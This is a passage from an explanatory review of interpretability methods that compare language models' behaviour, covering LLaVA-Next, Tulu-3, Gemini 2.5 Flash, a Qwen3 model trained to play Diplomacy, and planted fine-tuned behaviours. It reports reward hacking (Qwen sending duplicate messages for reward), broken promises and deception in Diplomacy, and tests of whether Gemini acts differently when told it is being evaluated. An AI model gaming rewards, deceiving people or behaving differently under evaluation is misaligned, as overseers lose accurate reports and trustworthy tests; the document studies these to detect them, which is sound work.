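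Human preferences are another possible cause. When Findeis and colleagues applied their toolkit to Chatbot Arena votes, voters' choices most favored structured formatting (a score of 0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Training models on such preferences could lead to longer answers and more lists without anyone deciding on either. These preferences are a less convincing explanation for the follow-up offers, because answers that ended with a follow-up question scored −0.03. Findeis and colleagues add that such scores are correlations, which can't establish why a voter chose an answer or what the voter meant to encourage.

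A deliberate decision would produce the same rising frequencies as an accident, so the answers alone can't show which one happened. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing training outputs with and without the creature words. Outsiders can't run that comparison for lists or follow-up offers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes incomplete public information about training as a limitation that has persisted through every generation of these models.

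## Effects of fine-tuning and of a system prompt: LLaVA-Next, Tulu-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash

OpenAI changes so much between releases that a difference in their answers could have many causes. A before-and-after comparison narrows down the causes. Jiang and colleagues compared LLaVA-Next with the model from which it was fine-tuned (trained further on new examples). They also traced a habit of another model, Tulu-3, to its fine-tuning data, and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers with and without a system prompt, a message that a developer places before the user's message.

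### LLaVA-Next and the stray "nobody"

Vicuna-7B is a small, text-only chatbot. LLaVA-Next, released in January 2024, can also read images, and its language part is a fine-tuned Vicuna. Jiang and colleagues gave both models the same 1,000 chat prompts and looked for what was more common in LLaVA-Next's answers than in Vicuna's.

In the paper's example, a user asked LLaVA-Next to talk dirty as if it were the user's girlfriend. The model refused, saying it could not "engage in explicit or inappropriate content", and then added, without a capital letter, "nobody likes a dirty talker".

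Jiang and colleagues call words such as "nobody" and "everybody" in these answers nonsensical artifacts. The missing capital in "nobody" suggests that the insult may have been an accident. LLaVA-Next may have failed to stop after its refusal and produced a stray "nobody". Since a language model continues whatever text is already there, it would then probably write a sentence starting with that word.

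The paper's summary table gives a gap of 8.6 points for the nonsensical artifacts, but its full list of findings has no such hypothesis. The largest gap in that list, 15.9 points, is for answers that appeal to common knowledge or imply that everyone agrees. The figures in the table and the list may come from different runs. The table's two figures for LLaVA-Next, 8.6 and 5, average 6.8, close to the average of 7.03 in the earlier post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*. The four figures in the full list average 5.9.

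One description is of a software fault and the other of a way of arguing, and that matters more than the difference in numbers. An LLM judge looking for appeals to common knowledge would count "nobody likes a dirty talker", but it would also count a fluent "as everyone knows", and it might miss an answer that ends with a lone "everybody". So the 15.9 points don't measure how often the fault occurs. Searching both models' answers for the two words would give a better figure in a few seconds.

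The table compares the SAE's findings with those of the two LLM-only methods from the ten-model comparison. The gaps are again verified differences in percentage points, and the matches are approximate.

| Trait more common in LLaVA-Next | SAE | Summarizing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to common knowledge | 15.9 | – | – |
| Dismissive or sarcastic attitude | 5.1 | – | – |
| Informal or opinionated tone | – | 7.0 | 5.0 |
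| Flawed reasoning or misread problems | – | 5.3 | – |
| Leaves out reasoning or explanation | – | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Clumsy, simple or unoriginal writing | – | – | 3.1 |
| Significant factual errors | – | 2.3 | – |
| Caveats and disclaimers | 1.4 | 1.7 | – |
| Corrupted characters | 1.3 | – | – |

The SAE's findings may overlap heavily. A judge could easily count "nobody likes a dirty talker" as dismissive too, so some of the 5.1 points may come from the same stray words. According to the hypothesis about corrupted characters, they appear especially when the model says it can't do something or doesn't know, which is also where the stray "nobody" appeared. Perhaps LLaVA-Next often fails to end a refusal cleanly and produces a random word or broken characters. The fine-tuning could have caused this, but so could the software that ran the model, for instance by using the wrong end-of-answer marker.

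The 1.3-point gap could be due to chance if corrupted characters are also common in Vicuna's answers. If Vicuna never produced any, then LLaVA-Next produced them in 13 out of 1,000 answers, which would be hard to explain by chance.

Someone choosing between the two models would care most about flawed reasoning and factual errors, and the SAE method found neither. Jiang and colleagues observe that SAE hypotheses tend to be about details, while LLMs pick up higher-level qualities such as bad reasoning. A wrong date looks much like a right one, and a bad argument can use the same words as a good one, so there may be no token on which a feature for errors would fire. Such features can exist, since the chat version of Gemma 2 had one that responded to text placing the Eiffel Tower in Texas. But for an SAE to tag errors in general, the reader model would have to detect each error as it processed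 the text, and the SAE would need a feature that covered many kinds of error.

The task was easier for the LLM-only methods here than in some other comparisons, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is far more capable than either of these small models and can catch their mistakes. GPT-4o had less of an advantage over ChatGPT when VibeCheck used it to look for ChatGPT's weaknesses, and it missed that ChatGPT makes facts up. The verified gap of 5.3 points for flawed reasoning may be too small, because the judge sees only the answer and can't tell whether the model misread the question.

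One LLM-only hypothesis from the clustering method, with a gap of 1.5 points, was less useful. It describes an answer that is either more complete than other models' answers or much less helpful, a description that fits nearly any answer.

Both LLM-only methods also reported that LLaVA-Next explains less, and the clustering method reported that its answers are concise. If its answers are shorter, the bias from answer length works against LLaVA-Next, which makes the largest gap more credible. The bias may also help explain why the SAE method produced only four valid hypotheses for LLaVA-Next, two of them with gaps below 1.5 points.

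*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* presents this comparison as a way to find out how training on images affects a language model. The comparison can't separate the images from the rest of the fine-tuning. LLaVA-Next was also trained on new questions and answers, and short or informal answers in that material could have changed its tone on their own. A better test would fine-tune a second copy of Vicuna on the same conversations with a written description in place of each image. Traits that appeared in LLaVA-Next but not in the second copy would be more likely to come from the images.

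### Tulu-3 and "I hope it is correct"

With Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from the training data to the model. They searched the data for something odd, guessed what the model might have learned from it, and then tested that guess on the model. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI, which made Tulu-3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released the data along with the model.

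They tagged 10,000 of the training examples, each a prompt with an answer for Tulu-3 to imitate. They then used NPMI, as in the role-play analysis, to find linked pairs of prompt and answer features. To avoid obvious pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", they favored pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

One strange result was that features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts co-occurred with features for "hope" in the answers. When Jiang and colleagues read the examples, they found mathematics problems whose answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

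An LLM that read the same examples in batches of a thousand, and proposed up to ten correlations for each batch, missed this one. Most of its proposals were obvious, such as that mathematical problems get step-by-step derivations. It also did poorly in a test with planted correlations. When 1% of a collection consisted of Croatian texts full of emojis, the LLM reported the link between Croatian and emojis in only one of ten batches. It did better with a link between baseball rules and slang, which it reported in all ten batches at the same 1% rate. The SAE method recovered both links.

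By comparing parts of the training data, Jiang and colleagues drew up a list of five features of a prompt that might trigger the phrase. These features tended to occur together in the training examples, so the examples alone couldn't show which of them mattered to the model. They therefore had an LLM write new problems in which the features varied separately:

- **Parts:** a problem had two or three numbered questions, a single question, or a single question with some of its information in a list.
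- **Characters:** a problem involved a named character, an unnamed character, or no character.
- **Subject:** a problem was about mathematics or coding.

The single questions with lists show whether a list alone is enough to trigger the phrase, and the unnamed characters separate the effect of a story from the effect of a name.

Tulu-3 had learned to write "I hope it is correct" when a problem had several parts and featured a character. The same combination triggered the phrase in some coding questions, even though the phrase is meant for answers to mathematics problems. Single questions without a character triggered it less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the model that Tulu-3 started from, never used the phrase.

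The phrase comes from a formatting instruction. The language model that wrote the mathematics answers in the training data was instructed to include it. Jiang and colleagues found the instruction in the paper that describes how the data was made, but it is unclear whether anyone intended Tulu-3 to learn to use the phrase.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can accidentally teach a model such habits, which may explain the phrase's odd trigger. Developers assemble training data from separate batches, or "chunks", each meant to teach one behavior. The examples in a batch may also share accidental traits, such as layout or vocabulary, and a model can learn to use those traits to decide how to respond. If most of the numbered story problems in Tulu-3's data come from a batch whose answers end with "I hope it is correct", the model may learn to add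 that sentence when a prompt contains numbering and a story, even if the prompt isn't mathematical.

Similar confusions have more serious effects in other models. Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They think something about the wording triggered a tendency to contradict the user, but they can't inspect a commercial model's training data to check.

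They found such cases with a search tool called SURF. It starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. An LLM writes about 360 prompts in each round, building each one from up to five attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". A judge scores the model's responses from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. The tool then weights each attribute $a$ by the scores of the best prompts so far that used it:

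$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of attributes in prompt $j$ and $s_j$ is its score. Attributes with more weight are more likely to appear in the next round, so the search concentrates on whatever makes the model fail. Of the search's final 75 prompts for Tulu-3, 85% led it to wrongly contradict the user. This figure doesn't measure how often Tulu-3 does this in ordinary use, because the search selects for failures.

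A companion tool, TURF, traces a failure back to the training examples that may have caused it. Murray and colleagues regard their approach as complementary to that of Jiang and colleagues, because they start from a behavior and look for its source in the data, while Jiang and colleagues start from the data and predict a behavior. To use SURF, someone has to describe the failure in advance, and few people would think to describe this one.

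An ordinary comparison of answers might also have missed the phrase, because general chat prompts may include too few numbered problems with a story for the "hope" feature to pass the 3-point cut-off. Searching the training data shows which prompts to try, but only if the developer has released the data.

The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Meta's training differs from Tulu-3's in many other ways. Retraining Tulu-3 with the sentence removed from its examples would test the explanation directly. Murray and colleagues removed data in this way to establish the causes of some of the failures they studied. Still, the wording matches so exactly that it's hard to think of another source.

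The sentence could mislead someone comparing models, because an LLM judge would probably count "I hope it is correct" as an expression of doubt. On a set of numbered word problems, Tulu-3 would then seem less confident than the other models, when it is only repeating a stock phrase unrelated to how likely its answer is to be right.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a message

The last comparison involves no training. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems from APPS, a coding benchmark, under three conditions. The system prompt was either "You are being evaluated" (in square brackets), "You are being deployed in production", or absent. They compared the answers given under each prompt with those given under none.

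AI developers have good reason to try this, because if a model behaves differently when told it is being tested, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

Both messages changed the answers a great deal. These are the SAE method's findings, with the gap from the answers without a message:

| Message | What became more common | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated | States the objective, as in "The problem asks us to" | 23.4 |
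| Evaluated | Gives a structured, step-by-step analysis or solution | 22.3 |
| Evaluated | Uses "The" to introduce a problem or formal analysis | 18.8 |
| Evaluated | Clarifies or reconsiders what the problem means | 18.7 |
| Evaluated | Uses certain punctuation in explanatory text | 15.5 |
| Evaluated | Formats code terms within explanations | 13.0 |
| Deployed | Breaks the problem into steps or cases | 18.2 |
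| Deployed | States a plan for solving the problem | 17.1 |
| Deployed | Uses a colon to introduce a detailed breakdown | 16.3 |
| Deployed | Explains the problem or solution before the code | 15.3 |
| Deployed | Explains limits, often those of a naive approach | 13.0 |

The figures in the summary table again differ from those in the full list. For the evaluation message, the table gives 19 points for structured thinking and 18 for formal definitions in an academic tone. The nearest entries in the list are 22.3 points for step-by-step analysis and 18.8 for the word "The". If the entry for "The" is the same finding as the one for formal definitions, the "academic tone" comes mostly from answers that open with "The problem describes".

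The eleven findings look like one change. If a message makes Gemini explain its code more often, every trait in the table will become more common, because an answer containing only code has no sentence that starts with "The problem", no colon that leads into an explanation and no plan. The hypothesis about punctuation passes the judge's check for the same reason, although a developer would learn almost nothing from it.

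All three methods found this change, and their largest gaps for the evaluation message were similar: 23.4 points for the SAE, 20.0 for clustering and 17.1 for summarizing. Summarizing also found that Gemini gave incomplete code or no code more often with either message, which a programmer would care about more. The increase was 12.5 points when Gemini was told it was deployed and 12.6 when it was told it was being evaluated.

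A length limit might explain the incomplete code. The reader model processed 6.3 million tokens for the 6,000 answers in this comparison, or about 1,050 tokens per answer, more than four times the average in the ten-model comparison. Jiang and colleagues analyzed only texts below 2,048 tokens. If Gemini's answers also stopped at a fixed length, longer explanations would leave less room for the program. Otherwise, the messages did make Gemini worse at its task.

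With the summarizing method, the evaluation message also appeared to lead to more correct programs, with a gap of 3.7 points. The judge can't reliably assess correctness, because it doesn't see the problem and can't run the code. APPS includes test cases, so running the programs against them would show whether either message affected correctness.

### Why this doesn't isolate the effect of being evaluated

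The deployment message had much the same effect as the message about testing, although its content is quite different. The table is therefore weak evidence that Gemini works more carefully when it thinks someone is testing it. The simplest explanation is that Gemini explains more whenever it receives a short, official-sounding message about its situation, and perhaps whenever it receives any system prompt.

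A control with a neutral message would separate these possibilities. It should have the same length and the same square brackets, but say nothing about testing or use, for example "You are reading a new message". Let $r_0$ be the share of answers with some trait when there is no message, $r_N$ the share with the neutral message and $r_E$ the share with the evaluation message. Then

$$r_E - r_0 = (r_N - r_0) + (r_E - r_N)$$

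The first bracket is the effect of adding a message, and the second is the effect of saying that this is an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues measured only the sum of the two. If step-by-step analysis rose by 22.3 points with the evaluation message and by 20 with the neutral one, the mention of an evaluation would account for only 2.3 points. Testing several wordings of each message would be better still, since the effect on Gemini may depend on one particular phrase.

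Comparing the evaluation and deployment answers directly would also help, and it would need no new answers or tags. Subtracting the published gaps is not a substitute, because the hypotheses for the two messages are worded differently. For documentation within the code, subtracting them gives opposite results depending on the method. According to the summarizing method, the deployment message raised the use of explanatory comments and similar documentation by 15.1 points, and the evaluation message raised it by only 2.75. With the clustering method, the rise was 15.85 points in explanatory comments for the evaluation message, and only 1.7 points in documentation of each function for the deployment message. The judge would have to apply one hypothesis, in the same words, to all three sets of answers to show which message had the larger effect.

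## A model learning to play Diplomacy, checked by human raters

LLM judges did nearly all the checking in the comparisons so far. Yan and colleagues also tested their findings on people, who found them much less useful than LLM judges did. The study compares how one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, behaves earlier and later in training as it learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### The game and its rewards

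In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. The map has 34 supply centers, which let a player keep armies and fleets, and whoever holds 18 of them wins. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate and then all submit secret orders at once. They don't have to keep their promises. Every unit is equally strong and there are no dice, so a player needs units to support one another to take a defended center, often with help from a rival.

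LLMs can play Diplomacy through a program that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that even fairly small models can finish games this way without special training. Qwen, however, was trained on the game with reinforcement learning. It played 128 games at each step, and the training then made its behavior in the higher-scoring games more likely. Two runs of 25 steps produced a total of 6,400 game records, and Yan and colleagues analyzed a sample of 1,800. Qwen kept improving in one run and stalled in the other.

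Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the page on which the company released the trained model, appears to describe the successful run. Qwen always played France, against six copies of xAI's Grok-4-fast that did not learn. It acted by calling software tools, for instance to send a message, write in its private diary, submit orders or end a phase of the game. If $c_t$ is the number of centers France holds after phase $t$, the reward for a game is

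$$R = \sum_t \left[(c_t - c_{t-1}) + 0.2\,(c_t - 3)\right] + 0.02\,m - 0.05\,n - 0.1\,e - 0.5\,v$$

Here $m$ is the number of messages sent in movement phases, $n$ is the number sent in other phases, and $e$ is the number of malformed tool calls. The last term penalizes a game record that exceeds the length limit ($v = 1$). France starts with three centers, so the second term rewards every phase in which France holds more than three. One message adds very little reward, but 50 messages add as much as capturing a center.

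Messages may explain much of Qwen's apparent progress. Between the first and last steps, its average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, while its centers rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. If those are counts at the end of a game, the extra 0.94 centers explain at most about 2.8 points: 0.94 for capturing them and $0.2 \times 0.94 \times 10 \approx 1.9$ for holding them through all ten phases. The other 2 points would then have to come from messages and fewer penalties. Qwen's turns per game rose from 117 to 221, and 104 extra messages would earn 2.08 points. If the counts are instead averages over a game, captures could explain more. Good Start Labs warn that the figures are training rewards, not a benchmark of how well the model plays.

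### Grouping features with Meta-Autointerp

The reader model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 262,000 features. Yan and colleagues tagged Qwen's turns and correlated each feature's activation with the training step. One measure was a rank correlation, which is high when a feature's activation keeps rising, whether quickly or slowly.

About 60% of features rose with training. Longer games could explain part of this, since Qwen took nearly twice as many turns by the end.

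A single rising feature may not mean much. One might fire on "our" and "your", another on "coordinate", and a third on "I propose". Together they suggest that Qwen is using more of the language of alliances. Yan and colleagues introduce a method, Meta-Autointerp, to find such groups.

An LLM first describes each feature separately, noting which words the feature fires on, where those words appear and what they might reveal about Qwen's behavior. It also rates how interesting the feature is from 1 to 5, with 1 for punctuation and 5 for something that exposes a software bug, a failure or an important learned habit. Features rated below 3 normally drop out. An LLM then sorts the rest into four to eight groups, keeping rising and falling features apart, and writes one hypothesis for each group. It is told to include typical words and phrases so that someone could check the hypothesis against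 a new text.

Jiang and colleagues had already used an LLM to merge features into hypotheses, but Yan and colleagues measured the effect of merging by testing single and grouped features side by side.

### Napoleon, foreign languages and repeated messages

As training went on, Qwen increasingly wrote like Napoleon. A group of four features captured this, and the features for "empire" and "royal titles" rose sharply at step 13. To check the trend without an SAE, Yan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list 20 to 50 keywords for each feature and counted them in Qwen's messages and diary. The counts closely followed the feature activations. Yan and colleagues also adjusted for the amount of text, so longer games can't explain the trend.

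Other features showed Qwen proposing formal alliances, issuing ultimatums and correcting itself in its reasoning. It also switched into languages such as French and Italian, and produced more garbled text. For comparison, Yan and colleagues had an LLM summarize each game, then each training step's games, and then propose hypotheses from those summaries. This LLM-only method mostly missed the small habits and reported broader changes, such as more alliances against Germany, more aggressive diplomacy and fewer errors with the tools.

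The reward formula has no term for royal titles or for speaking Italian. A grand manner may have won concessions from the other players, or the style may have drifted. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which discourages odd habits that don't improve the reward, but Good Start Labs did not use one.

The reward does explain one of the habits. Qwen learned to send the same message more than once, which earned 0.02 points each time. This is reward hacking, or scoring points in a way the designers didn't intend. More surprisingly, Qwen also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The features for duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries rose and fell together, and a simple text search for repeats confirmed both habits.

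Yan and colleagues conclude that a rewarded habit can spill over into similar actions that earn no reward. This is plausible, since the training may have made Qwen more likely to repeat itself whichever tool it was using. However, two habits that grow during the same run will correlate even if they have separate causes. Longer games could also have encouraged repetition by filling the record with near-identical text for Qwen to copy. Repeating the run without the reward for messages would show whether that reward caused the duplicate diary entries.

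### Spotting the failing run three steps early

The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, when the failing run fell behind. Yan and colleagues looked for an earlier sign of trouble. At each step, they trained a simple classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game record came from. They measured its success by the AUC, the chance that it scores a random record from one run above a random record from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUC passed 0.8 at step 6 and was nearly 1 after step 9.

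A single feature was responsible, one that fires when Qwen correctly uses the tool that ends a phase of the game. Its activation changed sharply from step 6 in the good run but stayed flat in the failing run, because Qwen never learned to use the tool. This could well be why the run failed, since an agent that can't end a phase may waste its turns and run into the length limit. Good Start Labs describe a run that took 95 hours for 25 steps. At that speed, a warning three steps ahead would save about 11 hours of training.

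This is the study's most practical finding, but it rests on one good run and one bad run. The classifier learned to tell the two runs apart, which isn't the same as predicting failure. If one run had greeted its rivals more politely, a politeness feature could have produced an equally high AUC. Someone monitoring a new run would also have no matching failed run to compare it with, and would need to know which features matter. In this case, counting calls to the tool would have given the same warning without an SAE, though the SAE helped by identifying which tool to count.

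### What three developers found helpful

In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy training system rated 54 hypotheses, each shown with three examples, without knowing which method had produced them. Fourteen came from the LLM's summaries, 20 from grouped features and 20 from single features. The developers judged, yes or no, whether each hypothesis was helpful for understanding how the model changed and whether its meaning was clear enough to apply to new examples. The scores are the shares of yes answers.

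| Source of hypothesis | Helpful | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| LLM summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The LLM summaries' lead over grouped features is too small to mean much. The 14 summaries received only 42 yes-or-no ratings for helpfulness, and luck alone would typically produce a gap of 6 or 7 points between two equally good methods. The gap between grouped and single features is much larger, though some of it may come from filtering. Yan and colleagues removed the less interpretable features before grouping, but drew the single features at random from the 200 most correlated with training.

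The instructions may also have favored the LLM summaries. Their example of a helpful hypothesis was that the agent uses "strategic deception to mislead opponents", and their example of an unhelpful one was that a token appears at the end of sentences. Summaries of whole games naturally produce hypotheses like the first, while single features are more likely to produce ones like the second.

None of the ratings measure whether a hypothesis is true. A developer can find it helpful to hear that Qwen has become more deceptive, even if it hasn't.

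### Whether the hypotheses helped an LLM judge

Yan and colleagues therefore tested the hypotheses on a task with a right answer. They showed three LLM judges two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. The judges answered once without a hint and once with a hypothesis as the hint, for example that imperial role-play increases. They tested each hypothesis on 50 pairs.

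They used McNemar's test to decide whether a hint helped. The test counts only the pairs on which the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Suppose a hint turns nine wrong answers into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one. If the hint had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The hint therefore counts as a significant help.

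The methods now ranked very differently. Hints from grouped features helped significantly 90% of the time, compared with 45% for single features and 21% for LLM summaries. Filtering out dull features improved the results for single features, but they still did worse than groups, which did about as well without the filter. So the groups' advantage seems to come from the grouping itself. A group covers more wordings than any of its members, which gives a judge more to look for.

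The 90% figure has a weakness because Yan and colleagues chose only one of the two excerpts at random. They centered the other on a place where the feature fired strongly, in text from the stage of training where the hypothesis predicted more of the behavior. A hint can therefore help even if the behavior never changed.

Suppose that 5% of excerpts contain imperial role-play both early and late in training. If the late excerpt is chosen because it contains role-play, a judge who follows the hint will be right 97.5% of the time, although the hint is false. With two random excerpts, the same judge would be right half the time. The test with the chosen excerpt therefore mainly shows that a hypothesis describes its features well. The LLM judges' agreement also rose from a kappa of 0.04 to 0.61 when they had a hint, but a clear description of something that hadn't changed could also produce that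 rise.

Yan and colleagues also ran the test with two random excerpts. The average gain in accuracy from SAE features fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 percentage points, so the features did carry information about training. LLM summaries raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points in both versions of the test, slightly more than the features did. The LLM-only method's low rate of significant results suggests that a few of its hypotheses helped a lot and most helped little.

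In the random version, even a large change normally produces a small gain. If role-play tripled from 5% of excerpts to 15%, a judge who relied on it and otherwise guessed would be right only 55% of the time, because most pairs would contain no role-play.

### Whether they helped people

In the second user study, 32 volunteers did the same task. Each saw five pairs of excerpts, once without hints and once with them, and most took about ten minutes. Three of them, chosen at random, received $25. The study tested 18 hypotheses, each on five pairs, and collected 277 responses.

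Without a hint, people were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The table lists how they did with each hint, and its third column gives the trend the hint described.

| Behavior in the hint | Source | Trend | Correct with hint | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims territory and spheres of influence | SAE | Rises | 100% | +52 |
| Focuses on fighting Germany | LLM | Rises | 89% | +41 |
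| Plays an emperor or monarch | SAE | Rises | 83% | +35 |
| Issues ultimatums | SAE | Rises | 80% | +32 |
| Builds coalitions against a shared enemy | SAE | Rises | 75% | +27 |
| Analyzes other players' incentives | SAE | Rises | 71% | +23 |
| Asserts military strength | SAE | Rises | 62% | +15 |
| Reflects on its own manipulation | SAE | Rises | 60% | +12 |
| Offers explicit exchanges | SAE | Rises | 46% | −2 |
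| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | Rises | 33% | −15 |
| Takes an aggressive or arrogant tone | LLM | Rises | 33% | −15 |
| Produces corrupted text | SAE | Rises | 29% | −19 |
| Runs into tool errors and bugs | SAE | Falls | 25% | −23 |
| Uses diplomacy to deceive | LLM | Rises | 25% | −23 |
| Takes risks in its opening moves | LLM | Rises | 22% | −26 |
| Collapses early in the game | LLM | Falls | 20% | −28 |
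| Writes in foreign languages | SAE | Rises | 20% | −28 |
| Struggles to submit its orders | LLM | Falls | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 hypotheses from grouped features raised people's accuracy when given as hints, but only one of the six from LLM summaries did. On average, the hypotheses from grouped features raised accuracy by about 9 points, while those from LLM summaries lowered it by about 16. Across all 18, the average change was less than one point.

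The scores in individual rows are very uncertain. If about half of the 277 responses came with a hint, each hypothesis received only about eight. With eight responses, random guessing would produce a score of at least 75% or at most 25% about 29% of the time, or for about five of the 18 hypotheses. Eleven had such scores, so luck in guessing can't explain them all. But people who saw the same hint also judged the same five pairs, and one or two misleading pairs could have led most of them to guess wrong.

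The last column doesn't correct for this. Yan and colleagues had collected answers to every pair without a hint, but they calculated every change in the table from the overall 48%. If the five pairs for "spheres of influence" were easy even without a hint, the hint helped by much less than 52 points.

All three hints about a falling behavior scored badly, averaging 15%. A falling trend is easy to get backwards, since the reader has to choose the excerpt with less of the behavior as the later one. The claims may also have been false. One hypothesis that the developers rated in the first study was that Qwen struggled more with tool-call syntax as training went on, almost the opposite of the hint that scored 0%. Two of the three hints came from LLM summaries, so they lowered that method's average more. Without these three, the average change would be +12 points for grouped features and −6 for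 LLM summaries.

### Why seeming helpful and being useful came apart

The developers had to decide whether a hypothesis was interesting and clear, while the volunteers had to find the behavior in 250 tokens, about half a percent of a 50,000-token game. The hypothesis "Collapses early in the game" is clear, and a developer would want to know about it, but a collapse unfolds over several game years, so no single message contains it.

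Readers also can't detect deception from an excerpt that contains only the message, because an offer of peace looks the same whether or not the sender means it. They have to know what happened next. To measure broken promises in Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues used one LLM judge to find promises in the messages and another to compare them with the orders that followed. They found that Qwen3 broke 34% of its promises of defense and 74% of its promises of support.

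Aggression is visible in a short excerpt, but it varies within a game. Duffy and colleagues found that Qwen3's messages became more aggressive as a game went on, even without training in Diplomacy. A message from the end of a game played early in training may therefore sound more aggressive than one from the start of a game played later in training, which would mislead anyone who followed the hint.

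Short excerpts suit SAE hypotheses much better than hypotheses from LLM summaries. Each SAE excerpt was centered on the words that made the feature fire, so a reader looking for "our borders" or "my empire" will probably find it. The excerpts for LLM summaries were centered on a passage that an LLM had quoted as an example, but a quotation can show only one moment of a long-term pattern. The one successful LLM hypothesis, about fighting Germany, is also the easiest to recognize from a few words, since it names a country and specific places on the map.

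Yan and colleagues agree that the short excerpts put the LLM summaries at a particular disadvantage. It would be fairer to show people several whole games, or a timeline of each, and ask which set came later. The LLM summaries might then do better than the features, because people could follow an alliance from the first offer to the betrayal.

Even with their advantage, the SAE hypotheses sometimes failed. The hint about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, though foreign languages ought to be easy to spot. Yan and colleagues found that several of the pairs for that hint contained no foreign language. A reader who finds nothing has to guess, or may see a faint sign of the behavior in the wrong excerpt. Other behaviors were too subtle for volunteers to judge quickly. LLM judges don't get tired or bored, so a hint that helps them may not help a person much.

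### Ten findings in a prompt

In a last test, Yan and colleagues turned their findings into advice for the original Qwen model, which had no Diplomacy training. They added ten behaviors to its system prompt, each with three examples quoted from training. Playing France, the model scored an average of 43.65 ± 8.06 with the advice and 38.20 ± 2.24 with the standard prompt, a gain of 5.45 points, or about 14.2%.

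They report a t statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006, so a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. But they also write that they ran ten games under each condition, and these numbers don't fit together. If the ± values are standard deviations and each condition had $n$ games, then

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

With $n = 10$ this gives 2.06, just below the usual threshold for significance. With $n = 20$ it gives the reported 2.91, and the p-value matches too.

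The scores themselves also point to 20 games. Duffy and colleagues define a game's score as

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + (Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Here $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the last year the player survives, up to the final year $Y_{\max}$, and $SC$ is the number of supply centers it holds at that point. The term in brackets counts only if the player wins, in year $Y_{\text{win}}$. Scores in the 30s and 40s imply that years count from 1900. Every term is a whole number, so an average over ten games can have at most one decimal place. The reported average of 43.65 therefore can't come from ten games, but 20 games totaling 873 would give it. Duffy and colleagues' standard benchmark also uses 20 games with the model as France.

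The appendix to the Diplomacy study reproduces the full prompt but doesn't give the number of games. Most likely, "ten" is a mistake and each condition had 20. In that case the improvement is statistically solid, although the percentage isn't very meaningful. If games ended in 1925, as in the benchmark, France got 25 points just for surviving. Without those points, the score rises from 13.2 to 18.65, a gain of 41%. The scores also varied far more with the advice than without it, so the advice may have produced a few outright wins and made little difference in other games.

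The SAE's contribution is much less certain. The control group had no extra advice, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of these ten findings from the effect of telling the model to play boldly. Duffy and colleagues had already shown, without using an SAE, that bold instructions can help a lot. Their prompt urged constant attack and warned that holding a position never wins. With it, a small model called Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France instead of three, and captured nearly twice as many centers.

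Yan and colleagues describe all ten behaviors as coming from grouped SAE features, but the last two, a focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, closely match hypotheses from the LLM summaries. Some of the quoted examples don't fit their headings. For instance, one example under the advice to make bold opening moves is "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". Several of the behaviors, including formal non-aggression pacts and risk-taking, had also failed to help people in the second user study.

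A better control would be a prompt of the same length containing generic strategic advice, or ten behaviors that didn't change during training. Removing behaviors from the original prompt one at a time would show which ones mattered. That prompt left out imperial role-play, so the experiment didn't test whether writing like Napoleon helps the model win as France.

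## A direct test against an LLM-only method: two planted behaviours and two Gemini releases

Most of the evidence that SAEs are better than LLMs at comparing models comes from Jiang and colleagues, who designed the SAE method and tested it against LLM-only methods with avoidable faults. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues published a direct test against a better LLM-only method. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda is an author of both papers, so the test did not come from a rival group.

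They ran both methods on three pairs of models:

- Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice
- Gemma 2 9B, a small chat model from Google, and a copy fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman
- the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview release from September 2025

The first two pairs contain planted behaviors, which researchers deliberately train into a model so that the correct answer is known. Nobody had documented the differences found between the two Gemini releases.

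### The improved LLM-only method

For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both models' answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly. A program then replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with one placeholder and records the original names. Otherwise, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" might be grouped separately, even though both are about verbosity.

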